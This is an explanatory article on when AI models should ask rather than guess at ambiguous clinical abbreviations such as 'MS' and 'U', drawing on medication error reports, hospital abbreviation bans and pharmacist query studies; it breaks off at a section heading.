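# When AI assistants should ask rather than guess at ambiguous clinical shorthand

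## Shorthand with several meanings, and what an assistant can do with it

Clinical shorthand is the abbreviations, acronyms, symbols and clipped words that doctors, nurses and pharmacists use in notes and orders. It includes initials, such as "BP" for blood pressure, and shortened words. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* gives the example "myocard infarc" for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. Shorthand saves time, and colleagues in the same field mostly read it without trouble.

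Much clinical shorthand has more than one meaning. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis (a disease of the brain and spinal cord), mental status (how alert and oriented a patient is), mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), morphine sulfate (an opioid painkiller) or magnesium sulfate (a drug that, among other uses, prevents seizures in pregnancy). Misreadings of such terms have harmed patients. AI models now encounter them too, when they summarise notes, draft orders and explain records to patients. An assistant that encounters "MS" can pick a meaning and carry on, or it can stop and ask. Neither is always right, because a question takes up a busy clinician's time and a wrong guess can put the wrong drug in an order.

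### How context settles the meaning, or fails to

Often a few neighbouring words are enough to settle what an abbreviation means. *Lutembacher's Syndrome Associated with Meningioma*, a case report on a patient with a rare heart condition, contains the phrase "severe MS with a mitral valve area of 1.1 cm2". Because the phrase gives a heart valve measurement, "MS" must mean mitral stenosis rather than multiple sclerosis. The patient also had a tumour of the membranes around the brain, so a reader who saw only "severe MS" might well have thought of multiple sclerosis.

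A dose can also indicate which drug is meant. Doctors usually order morphine in milligrams and magnesium sulfate in grams, so "MS 4 mg IV" (into a vein) points to morphine and "MS 4 g IV" to magnesium. Because the two orders differ by only one letter, the dose is not a reliable clue if the unit is missing or mistyped.

The type of ward is a weaker clue. In *Perspectives of providing magnesium sulfate to patients with preeclampsia and eclampsia*, nurse-midwives in Dar es Salaam described giving magnesium sulfate to prevent seizures in women with severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. "Give MS" on a maternity ward therefore probably means magnesium, but a woman there may also need morphine after a caesarean.

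Sometimes the context doesn't show which meaning is intended. In a list of past illnesses, "MS" alone could equally well mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Rodwin (2013), in *Why You Should Think Twice About Using Medical Abbreviations*, describes an 18-year-old with a history of "GBS", which could mean a group B streptococcus infection, which calls for antibiotics, or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that is treated quite differently. Rodwin grants that readers can often work out an abbreviation from its context. This is true, but it also gets them used to trusting their first reading.

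An abbreviation can also change meaning within a document, so a reader can't settle it once and apply the answer throughout. Moon (2012), in *Automatic word sense disambiguation of acronyms and abbreviations in clinical texts*, found that this happens in clinical notes, sometimes within a single sentence, although researchers who work on ordinary English often assume that a word keeps one meaning throughout a text. One note reported increased "T2 signal from C2 through T2 level", where the first "T2" is a type of MRI image and the second is a bone in the upper back.

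### Senses and how common they are

A *sense* is one of the meanings an abbreviation can have. An *expansion* is the full wording that a person or model puts in its place, and *disambiguation* is choosing among the senses from the surrounding text. A reader also has to notice that a word is shorthand, which is not always easy. Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, point out that "us" can be ultrasound or the pronoun.

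Journal articles usually give a term in full once, with the abbreviation beside it in brackets. Clinicians rarely do this in notes. *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* explains that they rely on the reader's familiarity with the term. This works as long as the reader is the one they had in mind.

*A sense inventory for clinical abbreviations and acronyms* (2014) catalogued 440 frequent short forms in dictated hospital notes and found 949 senses among them. In Moon's account of the same inventory, 276 of the short forms had only one sense in the notes sampled, and 164 had two or more. Even among those 164, one sense usually dominated. For 83% of all 440 short forms, a single sense accounted for more than 95% of uses.

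So an assistant that always picks the most common meaning will usually be right, but its errors will fall on unusual patients and look just like its correct answers. The most common meaning also varies by place. "FSH" normally means follicle-stimulating hormone, but nearly half the uses in Moon's sample referred to Fairview Southdale Hospital, a local hospital. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) compared the approved abbreviation lists of two American hospitals and found that "AA" meant Alcoholics Anonymous at the one in Florida and acute appendectomy at the one in Idaho.

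Some double meanings make no practical difference. The "SA" in the name of a heart drug can mean "slow acting" or "sustained action", but the patient takes the same tablet either way. Moon found that the surrounding text often did not settle whether "MP" meant metatarsophalangeal, which refers to a joint in the foot, or metacarpophalangeal, which refers to a joint in the hand. Of these two abbreviations, only "MP" could justify interrupting someone to ask.

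### Three sources of error

People misread shorthand for three reasons, and asking the user helps more with some than with others. All three appear in the *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors.

One reason is *misread characters*. A doctor writes "4U" for four units, a nurse sees "40", and the patient gets ten times the dose. Poor handwriting causes many such errors, but typed text can be misread too. With no space, "propranolol20 mg" can look like 120 mg because the final "l" resembles a 1. Dictation can put the wrong characters in the record before anyone reads it. Moon found a "PAC pump" that should have been a PCA pump, a device that lets patients control their own pain relief.

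*Ambiguity*, which researchers also call aleatoric uncertainty, is uncertainty that lies in the text itself, because the text can have more than one meaning. "D/C", for example, can mean discharge or discontinue. ISMP warns that staff who see it on a list of medicines for a patient going home may stop drugs that the patient should keep taking. These staff may already know both meanings, and more medical knowledge would not tell them which one the writer meant.

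The remaining reason is *ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, on the part of the reader or the model. "APAP" means acetaminophen (paracetamol), and ISMP lists it because some readers do not recognise it, though it is clear to a pharmacist. Harshe and colleagues asked doctors and nurses to send in unfamiliar acronyms from patients' notes, and nobody could identify "AVCOOBTC" or "WOALS".

A clarifying question works best when shorthand is ambiguous, because the writer knows which meaning was intended. ISMP therefore requires a reader who is uncertain to check with the person who used the abbreviation. But an assistant's user is often not the person who wrote the shorthand.

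Not knowing a term is a weaker reason to ask. An assistant can look up "APAP" in a dictionary, and a doctor who has to explain routine terms to an assistant will soon stop using it. Asking still helps with purely local or private shorthand, which no dictionary contains.

Someone who misreads a character doesn't realize there is anything to ask. A nurse who misreads a dose as "40" is unaware of any other reading, and will ask only if something else alerts them, such as a dose far outside the normal range. The same is true of a reader who knows only one meaning of a term. A doctor who has only ever seen "MS" used for multiple sclerosis will not doubt that reading.

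### What the assistant can do

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a colleague's note that contains "PMH: MS, HTN", meaning a past medical history of MS and hypertension. The assistant has six options.

| Option | What the doctor gets |
|---|---|
| Silent expansion | "History of multiple sclerosis and hypertension." |
| Stated assumption | "History of multiple sclerosis (I am assuming this is what 'MS' means) and hypertension." |
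| List of senses | "History of hypertension and 'MS', which could be multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis." |
| Clarifying question | "Does 'MS' mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis here?", and no summary until the doctor replies |
| Looking the term up in the record | A summary based on other entries, for example a heart scan that shows a narrowed mitral valve |
| Abstention | "History of hypertension and 'MS'. I have not expanded 'MS' because its meaning is unclear." |

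Silent expansion is the fastest option, and it is what everyone wants for the many abbreviations with only one realistic meaning. But once "multiple sclerosis" has replaced "MS", the next reader cannot see that the original was ambiguous. Harshe and colleagues describe an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations from speech, which turned "Sciton BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, into "Sciton Brazilian Butt Lift". That mistake is easy to spot, but they also cite a patient whom clinicians believed for four years to have cerebral palsy because someone had misunderstood "CP", short for cleft palate. Such errors persist when old notes are copied into new ones.

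Stating an assumption takes half a line and keeps the doubt visible, but it protects the patient only if somebody reads it and knows enough to object. The assistant can instead list the possible meanings and let the user choose, but the list is useful only if it is short. *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Liu, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) reports 142 senses of "PA", including physician assistant, psoriatic arthritis and Pennsylvania, so the assistant must first rule out most of them.

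An assistant can look the term up without interrupting anyone. This helps when it doesn't know the term, and it can also resolve some ambiguity, since the rest of the record may show which meaning is intended. The danger is that the assistant will take an earlier error in the record as confirmation of the wrong meaning, as the "CP" case suggests. Abstaining avoids a false answer but leaves the work undone, so it is safe only if someone does the work later.

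An assistant can combine these options, for example by searching the record first and then asking about the two senses that remain. AI developers' guidance leaves room for this judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, with more weight on understanding what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the revised document, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings where it can and seek clarification as needed. The need for clarification depends on the stakes and on who is available to answer.

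### Who is there to answer

Asking is easiest when a clinician is writing an order. Suppose a doctor types "MS 4 IV now" and leaves out the unit. The doctor is at the keyboard and knows which drug "MS" means, so one short question gets a reliable answer within seconds, before anyone gives the patient anything.

When the user is *a clinician reading a colleague's note*, the colleague may have gone home. The user may be able to supply background, such as that the note came from a heart clinic, but may also be guessing about the meaning. An assistant that treats the reply as settled fact could then be relying on the clinician's guess instead of its own. Searching the record, or giving a short list of possible meanings and suggesting that the user contact the writer, may help more than asking the user.

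*A patient reading their own record* is a newer case. Harshe and colleagues trace it in the United States to a 2020 federal rule that gives patients access to their electronic records. Patients can rarely say what a doctor meant by "MS unchanged". An assistant that expands this as multiple sclerosis, when the doctor meant mental status, may frighten the patient. But most patients can answer "Has a doctor ever told you that you have multiple sclerosis?", and their answer may indirectly settle what the abbreviation means.

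The last case is *software that processes records with nobody present*. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) describes an example in which Anthropic's Claude models read patient records and filled in answers for a registry, a database that pools standard facts about patients from many hospitals. Nobody was there to answer a clarifying question, so the researchers gave the models a standing instruction to answer when confident and decline when not. When a registry question had a fixed set of answers, the model had to pick one or explicitly abstain.

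### Calibration

An instruction of that kind depends on the model's *calibration*, which is the match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If an assistant gives 90% confidence for each of 100 expansions, about 90 of them should be correct. If only 70 are, the assistant is overconfident, and a rule that lets it answer whenever its stated confidence is 90% will produce three times as many errors as intended.

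An assistant's confidence is useful for deciding when to ask only if that confidence is lower on the notes where its expansion is likely to be wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee this. If an abbreviation has the same sense in 95% of notes, an assistant that ignores the context, always picks that sense and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is just as confident when the rare sense comes up and it is wrong.

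A low confidence figure doesn't show why the assistant is unsure. It may be only 50% sure what "MS" means because the note fits two diseases equally well, in which case the doctor who wrote the note can quickly say which one they meant. If it is 50% sure of "APAP" because it has rarely seen the term, it should look it up in a dictionary.

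## What medication error reports say about abbreviations

Most of the evidence that clinical shorthand harms patients comes from error reports, which hospital staff file when a drug order goes wrong or nearly does. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, still relies on American figures from 2004 to 2006. They come from MEDMARX, a database run for subscribing hospitals by the US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. In that period, 682 facilities submitted 643,151 medication error reports. Staff gave an abbreviation as a cause in 29,974 of them, or 4.7%.

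A team from the US Pharmacopeia and Rutgers University published an analysis of those reports in 2007. They searched the records by computer for abbreviations already known to cause trouble, then read the records that the search could not sort. They dropped 11,821 records that had too little detail to show which abbreviation caused the error, and based all the detailed counts on the other 18,153.

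### How often patients came to harm

Staff graded each event on a scale from A to I, which hospitals outside the United States use too.

| Category | What happened | Share of the 18,153 reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | Something could have caused an error, but no error occurred | 28% |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | 67.2% |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | 3.8% |
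| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring | About 0.7% |
| E to I | Harm: temporary and needing treatment (E), causing or prolonging a hospital stay (F), permanent (G), needing treatment to keep the patient alive (H), or death (I) | 0.3% (54 reports) |

About 95% of the reports therefore concern something that never reached a patient, and more than a quarter concern no error at all. The 54 harmful reports amount to roughly one for every 13 facilities over three years. According to StatPearls, there are anecdotes of patients being harmed, but good clinical evidence that abbreviations are dangerous is lacking. The MEDMARX numbers don't contradict that, but they do show which abbreviations turn up when harm occurs, and these are not simply the ones staff report most.

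### Common abbreviations and dangerous ones

The table lists the five largest groups of reports and two smaller groups with plainly ambiguous abbreviations. The last two columns show the best-known error for each.

| Shorthand | Reports | Usual mistake | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| QD (once daily) | 7,827 (43.1%) | Read as QID, four times daily | Misread characters |
| U (units) | 2,378 (13.1%) | Read as 0 or 4 | Misread characters |
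| cc (millilitres) | 2,281 (12.6%) | Confused with U | Misread characters |
| MS or MSO4 (morphine sulfate) | 1,768 (9.7%) | Taken for magnesium sulfate | Misread characters or ambiguity |
| Decimals such as 5.0 or .5 | 666 (3.7%) | Decimal point missed | Misread characters |
| "x 3 d" | 216 (1.2%) | Three days or three doses | Ambiguity |
| d/c | 200 (1.1%) | Discharge or discontinue | Ambiguity |

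"U" accounts for 30 of the 54 reports that involved harm, although "QD" has more than three times as many reports overall. The analysts listed the five groups with the most notable harm, which together cover 37 of the 54. "QD" is not on that list, so it can account for at most the other 17. At most 0.2% of "QD" reports therefore involved harm, compared with 1.3% of "U" reports.

The size of each dosing error helps explain the difference. Someone who reads "QD" as "QID" gives four times the daily amount, which patients will tolerate for a while with many drugs. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Abbreviations* (2005), an advisory based on more than 200 reports from the state's hospitals, describes a patient who got the antibiotic azithromycin four times a day instead of once and was unharmed. Someone who reads "U" as a zero gives ten times the dose, and doctors order insulin and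 the blood thinner heparin in units. In another Pennsylvania case, an older man twice received 50 units of insulin instead of 5.

Shortened drug names such as "nitro" and "IV vanc" had the highest rate of harm, at 2 of 31 reports, though two cases are too few to make that rate reliable. Both patients needed treatment to keep them alive. These cases suggest that an assistant shouldn't decide when to ask based on how often an abbreviation causes problems. It may be more important to ask about a rare abbreviation in an order for a dangerous drug than about "QD".

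### What typing fixes

In about three-quarters of the 18,153 reports, the abbreviation's main danger is that its characters will be misread. The two plainly ambiguous groups, "x 3 d" and "d/c", make up 2.3%. Adding the whole morphine group brings this to 12%, but that is too high because the group includes "MSO4", which has only one meaning but differs from "MgSO4" (magnesium sulfate) by a single letter. The group also includes "MS", which can mean morphine or magnesium sulfate however clearly it is written. These shares are rough because they are based on what usually goes wrong with each abbreviation, as the published counts don't show what went wrong in each report.

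Doctors in 2004 still wrote many orders by hand. Typed orders prevent most misread characters, since few people will mistake a "U" for a zero on a screen. An AI model has the same advantage when it receives text rather than a scan of a handwritten page. But "d/c" and "x 3 d" are just as ambiguous when typed. Typing also hides earlier mistakes, because a number that somebody misread and then typed into the record looks like any other.

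Typed records are also full of shorthand. Harshe and colleagues quote one sentence from a doctor's progress note that contains twelve acronyms, three other abbreviations and only 14 ordinary words. Readers of typed letters often misinterpret such shorthand. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a 2015 study in which researchers showed local general practitioners (GPs) the six most common abbreviations from a Sydney hospital's electronic discharge letters, in their original context. As many as 47% of the GPs misread them. In a later Australian study, 99% of 802 discharge letters contained abbreviations, and 254 GPs and 62 junior hospital doctors interpreted 20 clinically important ones inconsistently.

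None of those doctors had trouble with handwriting, at least in the Sydney study. Some will have known two meanings and picked the wrong one, and others won't have known the term at all, but the percentages don't separate the two groups.

### Three patients

The MEDMARX analysts described three patients in detail. They did not report anyone hesitating between two meanings in any of these cases.

One patient, a 62-year-old with a viral infection, was on haemodialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood when the kidneys have failed. The order was for acyclovir "with HD", meaning with haemodialysis. Someone misread "HD" as "TID", which means three times daily. A dialysis patient should have intravenous acyclovir once a day, after dialysis, because failing kidneys clear the drug slowly. This patient got three doses a day for two days, became delirious and died.

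The prescriber could have explained "HD" in one word, but whoever saw "TID" saw an ordinary instruction and had no reason to ask. The warning sign was three daily doses for a patient with failed kidneys. A pharmacist, or software that checks doses against kidney function, could have caught that without suspecting an abbreviation. The useful question would have been "Do you really want this three times a day for a dialysis patient?", which the prescriber could have answered immediately.

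The published harm counts include one death under "TID". That death is probably this patient's, although the prescriber never wrote "TID". If so, the case is listed in the database under the abbreviation the reader thought they saw.

In the second case, a prescriber ordered hydromorphone, a strong opioid, at "2 µg/mL" (2 micrograms per millilitre) through an epidural, a fine tube next to the spine. The pharmacist entered 500 mg in 250 mL and labelled the bag "2 mg/mL", a thousand times too strong. A nurse gave it, and the patient's breathing slowed so badly that staff had to put in a breathing tube and start mechanical ventilation, then give chest compressions and an antidote.

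Asking the prescriber would have prevented this, but again the pharmacist saw nothing to ask about. The nurse had a better chance of catching the error, because the label did not match the order, and could have called the pharmacy after comparing the two. The size of the dose was another clue. The bag held more than a thousand times the dose in one of the Pennsylvania reports, an ordinary hydromorphone order of 0.2 to 0.4 mg. An AI assistant that saw only the pharmacy's entry would have found "2 mg/mL" clear, and could have interpreted it correctly while the patient was getting a dangerous overdose.

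The third patient, a 53-year-old man, had chest pain that a cardiologist attributed to his stomach or gut. The treatment was an "MDX/GI" cocktail, which the pharmacy mixed from Mylanta (an antacid), a drug for gut spasms and Xylocaine (a brand of the local anaesthetic lidocaine). He had a well-documented lidocaine allergy. He struggled to breathe, the staff called the emergency team, and adrenaline revived him.

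Asking the prescriber might well have failed here, because neither the doctor nor the nurses knew that the cocktail contained lidocaine. The prescriber knew which mixture to order and could have confidently confirmed it. The pharmacy had the recipe, so a nurse who asked the pharmacy what was in the cocktail would have got a useful answer. An assistant with access to the recipe and the allergy list could have raised the alarm without asking. This case weakens the usual argument for asking the writer, that the writer knows what the shorthand means, because a person can use a short name correctly for years without knowing everything it covers.

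### When the context supports the wrong reading

The Pennsylvania reports show how context can make a misreading seem correct. A prescriber ordered magnesium sulfate for a 45-year-old woman by writing "MgSo4 2g IV x 1 dose". The ward clerk and the nurse read this as 2 mg of morphine sulfate, and the woman received morphine. She was in pain, so morphine seemed reasonable. The unit should have alerted the staff to the error, but they also misread grams as milligrams, so the whole order made sense to them. An assistant that relies on the surrounding text could make a similar mistake if the notes often mention pain.

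Another pharmacy misread an order to increase Diovan, a blood pressure drug, to 80 mg twice a day. The doctor had scrawled an upward arrow for "increase", and the pharmacy read it as a 1, which made the dose 180 mg. No 180 mg form of Diovan existed, which was a strong reason to phone the prescriber, but the pharmacy settled on 160 mg, the nearest plausible dose. The patient took one dose of it, without harm. People worry that AI models will guess in the same way.

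A spoken check worked better in a case that the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority took from a national reporting programme. A nurse noted a patient's usual insulin dose as "4U", and a doctor misread it and ordered 44 units. The patient received one overdose. The next time, the nurse said, "Here's your insulin, 44 units", and the patient replied that he took 4. The nurse had no doubts about the dose, but stating this assumption aloud exposed the error because the patient knew the right number.

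In intensive care there may be no time for any of this. Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *PLACID*, describe an incident from a study by Berger and colleagues in the *Journal of Critical Care*. One clinician wrote "CA" to mean cancer, and another took it to mean cardiac arrest. Staff began resuscitation that the patient did not need and gave harmful doses of catecholamines, drugs such as adrenaline that stimulate the heart and raise blood pressure. The error also delayed the patient's chemotherapy.

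Both meanings of "CA" are common in hospitals, so the abbreviation is truly ambiguous. But a clinician who believes a patient's heart has stopped can't wait for whoever wrote the note to reply, and checking for a pulse is faster and more reliable than asking what the note means. An assistant could help more earlier, when it prepares the summary the clinician will read. If it can't tell which meaning is right, it should leave "CA" unexpanded and mark it as unclear.

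### How far to trust the counts

The MEDMARX figures probably include many abbreviations that nobody misread. During these years the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, was pressing them to stop using a short list of risky abbreviations, and about three-quarters of the 18,153 reports concern items on that list. Staff blamed abbreviations for about 1% of reported medication errors before the Commission's safety goals came in, and for an average of 4.5% between 2003 and 2006. Abbreviations can hardly have become four times as risky so quickly, and the analysts attributed the rise to greater awareness.

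Hospitals also had a practical reason to log every case. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority reported that, from January 2005, the Commission's inspectors marked a hospital down for any banned abbreviation on a chart, even if a pharmacist had already checked the meaning with the prescriber and written it down. A "QD" that everybody understood could count as a failure. The MEDMARX entries fit this. Reporters could choose more than one type of error per report, and two-thirds of their choices were "prescribing error", while only about a fifth were a wrong dose or quantity. So 4.7% is a poor estimate of how often shorthand misleads anyone.

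Over-reporting of this kind distorts the comparison between "QD" and "U" less, because both were on the banned list and hospitals had the same reason to report harmless uses of each. "U" still caused far more harm per report. But nobody counted how often doctors wrote either abbreviation, so the figures do not measure the risk of writing "U" on a single order.

Other faults in the data lead to undercounts. Reporting was voluntary, and staff can report only the mistakes they notice. If a nurse reads "MS" as the wrong drug and the patient seems fine, there may never be a report. The analysts thought that reporters had also been cautious in grading harm, particularly for "U", morphine and magnesium. The analysts dropped 11,821 records, 39.4% of the total, which would contain about 35 more cases of harm if the rate was the same. A database of medication errors will also miss most mistakes about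 diagnoses, such as a summary that changes mitral stenosis to multiple sclerosis. Those mistakes matter a great deal for an assistant used mainly for notes and letters.

### A recent hospital with almost no reports

Abbreviations accounted for a much smaller share of errors in recent figures from Saudi Arabia. Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of medication errors across therapeutic drug classes*, analysed 6,546 voluntary reports made at a 500-bed hospital in Makkah between January 2023 and August 2025. Staff blamed a prohibited abbreviation in 3 of the 6,496 reports with a recorded cause, or 0.05%, which is about a hundredth of the MEDMARX share. They blamed poor handwriting in 22 reports and problems with the electronic system in 1,064.

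Computers may have nearly solved the problem of misread handwriting, but the two figures do not establish that they have solved the whole abbreviation problem, because the figures measure different things. MEDMARX counted a report if an abbreviation was one of several causes, while the Makkah data give a single cause for each report. The Saudi category also covers only prohibited abbreviations, so a permitted one with two meanings would have to go under another heading. Staff classed 2,502 reports as an incorrect, unclear or missing dose and 1,243 as an incorrect, unclear or missing frequency. Ambiguous shorthand could have caused some of these, but the published categories don't show whether it did. Wali and colleagues warn that voluntary reports describe the errors people choose to report and cannot show how often errors happen.

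*Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records*, a survey of how well people understand such terms, recommends that hospitals officially report near misses from abbreviations as well as errors. For anyone designing an assistant that asks questions, the most useful addition to these reports would be whether the reader had any doubt before acting. The published counts from MEDMARX and Makkah don't include this, so nobody can tell from them how many errors a willingness to ask would have prevented and how many were made by people who felt sure.

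## How hospitals ban risky abbreviations and query unclear orders

Hospitals guard against misread shorthand mainly by banning the riskiest abbreviations and expecting a pharmacist or nurse who finds an order unclear to contact the prescriber. If the people writing orders follow the ban, it can also protect a reader who would feel sure of the wrong meaning and so wouldn't query the order.

### The two lists

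The Joint Commission warned hospitals about abbreviations in 2001 and a year later approved a safety goal that required each hospital to keep a list of terms not to use. It issued its own "Do Not Use" list in 2004, according to its *Facts About the “Do Not Use” List/Prohibited Abbreviations*. Seven of the nine entries are abbreviations: "U" (units), "IU" (international units, which can look like "IV"), "QD" (daily), "QOD" (every other day), and "MS", "MSO4" and "MgSO4" for morphine and magnesium sulfate. The other two require doctors to write "5 mg" instead of "5.0 mg" and "0.5 mg" instead of ".5 mg", because a reader who misses the decimal point would read "5.0" as 50 and ".5" as 5.

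Of the nine, only "MS" is on the list because it has two meanings. The others are there mainly because they look like something else, which is less of a problem in typed text.

ISMP's list, updated in 2024, has about 80 entries, all taken from error reports. ISMP applies it to speech, handwriting and electronic text, including drug labels and the screens of infusion pumps. These entries cause trouble even in clear type:

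| Shorthand | What the writer meant | What readers took it for |
|---|---|---|
| IT | Intrathecal (into the fluid around the spinal cord) | Into the windpipe, into a tumour, or inhalation therapy |
| SSRI | Sliding scale regular insulin (a dose that depends on blood sugar) | Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, a type of antidepressant |
| NoAC | Novel oral anticoagulant, a blood thinner | No anticoagulant |
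| AZT | Zidovudine, an HIV drug | Azithromycin, azathioprine or aztreonam |
| UD | As directed | Unit dose, so that a patient got a diltiazem infusion (a heart drug) as a single dose |
| x1 | Give once | Give for one day |

ISMP recommends writing out all six in words. It puts a dagger next to entries that are mostly a problem in handwriting, such as "QD" and "cc", and none of these six has one. Developers of an assistant for typed orders could therefore start with the entries that have no dagger. These include "U", so ISMP does not regard it as purely a handwriting problem.

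The list also covers invented names for mixtures, including "GI cocktail", the mixture that nearly killed the man with the lidocaine allergy. ISMP accepts such names only if the contents are standardised and prescribers, pharmacists and nurses can easily look them up, which would have helped in his case.

ISMP accepts some abbreviations. Its recommended wording includes "mL" for millilitre and "mcg" for microgram, and it asks writers to define any uncommon or ambiguous term. Its advice also changes. In the 2024 edition of its list, ISMP told staff to write "QHS" instead of "HS" for "at bedtime", so an assistant using an older edition could write orders in wording that ISMP now discourages.

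### The Joint Commission's list in 2026

The Joint Commission removed the list from its requirements for hospitals on 1 January 2026. *Accreditation 360* (2025), its webinar on the revised manual, announced the change. Hospitals must still use standardised terms, abbreviations and dose designations, but the manual no longer names "U" or "MS" as forbidden.

The deletion doesn't mean the Commission now considers these abbreviations safe. In its July 2025 newsletter, the Joint Commission (2025) said it was cutting 48% of its detailed hospital requirements to reduce the burden on hospitals and follow federal rules more closely. Its *Prepublication Standards* (2025) put the list in a broad class of deleted rules that either have a more direct replacement or have moved into guidance for inspectors. Hospitals can still keep the ban as their own policy.

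Hospitals previously had a specific requirement to clarify concerns about medication orders. In the same revision, the Joint Commission's *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025) moved it under a general requirement to handle medicines according to law and accepted standards.

Other documents are out of date. NursingCenter's *Medical Abbreviations to Avoid* (2026), a reference card for nurses dated January, still presents the list as an official minimum. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations* (2024) still says organisations must include the Commission's items in their own lists. An assistant that relied on either page would misstate the current rule for hospitals, although its advice to write "units" would still be good.

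### How well the bans worked

Bans did not work very well at first. In Joint Commission inspections, the share of hospitals that complied fell from 75.2% in 2004 to 64.2% in the first half of 2006. Inspectors became stricter in 2005, which may explain the drop. Still, two years after the list appeared, more than a third of the hospitals inspected failed to keep nine banned items out of their orders.

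Home health agencies also had trouble with the abbreviation standard. Relias Media's *Education on 'do-not-use' abbreviation list needed* reported that 16% broke it, making it the second most problematic standard for organisations the Commission accredited. The Commission's head of home care accreditation blamed a lack of staff training. Every agency had a list, but staff did not apply it consistently.

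These difficulties kept the list short. The Joint Commission received 5,227 responses to a public consultation, and more than 80% supported a "Do Not Use" list, but there was less support for expanding it. Candidates for addition included "cc", "µg" and all abbreviated drug names. *Adding to do not use’ list requirement is dropped* reports that the Commission added nothing because organisations were still struggling with the existing items. It also dropped a requirement that each organisation add three abbreviations of its own. Some candidates were more dangerous than items already on the list. Shortened drug names had the highest rate of harm in the MEDMARX reports, and "µg" appeared in the order that led to the thousandfold hydromorphone overdose.

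More recently, between May 2024 and May 2025, inspectors recorded 46 failures by hospitals to follow their list of prohibited abbreviations, the most common failure in the manual's chapter on managing information. The Joint Commission did not give the number of inspections alongside this count, so it can't be compared with the 64.2%. In the same period, inspectors recorded 223 failures to clarify concerns about medication orders, nearly five times as many. Those concerns could be about anything in an order, including the dose or the choice of drug, but hospitals still seem to have had more trouble with querying orders than with avoiding banned abbreviations.

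The ban has always had gaps too. It originally covered handwritten orders, free text typed into a computer and preprinted forms. The Joint Commission's *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List of Abbreviations* (2015) still exempted preprogrammed software, such as electronic ordering systems. By 2022 the rule also covered electronic medication records, but the Joint Commission's *Managing Health Information* allowed banned terms that a software company had built in and users could not edit. The rule applied only to orders, preprinted forms and documents about medicines. A doctor who wrote "PMH: MS" in an ordinary clinic note was probably not breaking it, so the rule did little to help an assistant that has to summarise such notes.

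### How often pharmacists query a prescription

The MEDMARX analysts, citing a 1995 study, wrote that pharmacists had to clarify and correct about 30% of handwritten prescriptions. That figure dates from the era of paper orders, and more recent studies found far lower rates.

*Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists' Clarification Calls* covers four community pharmacies in St John's, Newfoundland, around 2011. Pharmacists there made 200 clarification calls for 18,042 new prescriptions, about one for every 90. They queried an estimated 1.33% of handwritten prescriptions and 0.66% of those produced by electronic records. These two rates are uncertain because they seem to rest on the pharmacists' own estimates of how many prescriptions were electronic.

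*Assessment of ePrescription quality* found that staff at three mail-order pharmacies in February 2006 queried new electronic prescriptions more often than others, at 2.0% compared with 1.2%. The difference came mainly from questions about the dose and directions for use. Perhaps early software made it easy to send directions that were legible but incomplete or wrong for the drug.

*Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* reported a still higher rate. Community pharmacists contacted hospitals regarding 10,153 of the 184,688 prescriptions they dispensed, or about 5%.

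All these figures count queries of every kind, and only some of those queries will have been about abbreviations. The figures also leave out every prescription that a pharmacist misread with confidence. A low query rate could mean that prescriptions are clear or that readers are missing problems.

### What a query costs and what it achieves

Calls in Newfoundland averaged 9.1 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.6 minutes. That is a serious interruption for a pharmacist with a queue of patients. But because calls were rare, they took only about 30 hours in total for all 18,042 prescriptions, or roughly six seconds each. Asking is manageable if staff query about 1% of prescriptions. If they queried 30% at nine minutes a call, the average would be almost three minutes for every prescription.

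Asking a doctor who is still typing the order would take an assistant much less than nine minutes, because nobody has to find the doctor or reopen a finished task.

Community pharmacists made 384 queries about cancer drugs taken by mouth, and 295 (77%) led to a changed prescription. The researchers graded how significant each pharmacist's intervention was. All 19 "extremely significant" queries led to a change, as did 48 of 62 "very significant" ones and 68 of 113 "significant" ones. Of the 190 queries outside these three grades, 160 (84%) also led to a change. The share of queries that lead to a change is therefore a poor measure of how much they matter, since a doctor may readily agree to a minor correction.

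Whether doctors accept a query also depends on its type. *Usefulness of protocol-based pharmacotherapy management by pharmacists in cancer patients* describes an outpatient chemotherapy unit where pharmacists made 480 queries in a year and doctors accepted 76% of them. They accepted 94.8% of the 116 queries about errors in an order, but only 63.8% of the 94 about hepatitis B, which some cancer treatments can reactivate. Doctors may be more willing to correct an error in their orders than to take advice about care.

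A clarifying question about shorthand can be useful even when the order stays the same. If a pharmacist asks whether "MS" means morphine and the doctor confirms it, nobody edits the order, but the pharmacist no longer has to guess. Studies that count only changed orders will miss this benefit. They also can't show how often the pharmacist would have guessed right without asking, which the designer of an AI assistant would need to know to decide whether a question is worth asking.

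The chemotherapy unit later introduced protocols that let pharmacists order certain tests themselves. This makes sense for questions that keep getting the same answer. A clinic could similarly tell an assistant once that "FSH" in its notes means the local hospital, so the assistant would not have to ask again. But a standing answer for "MS" in orders would be dangerous, because the meaning can change from patient to patient.

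### Why staff don't always ask

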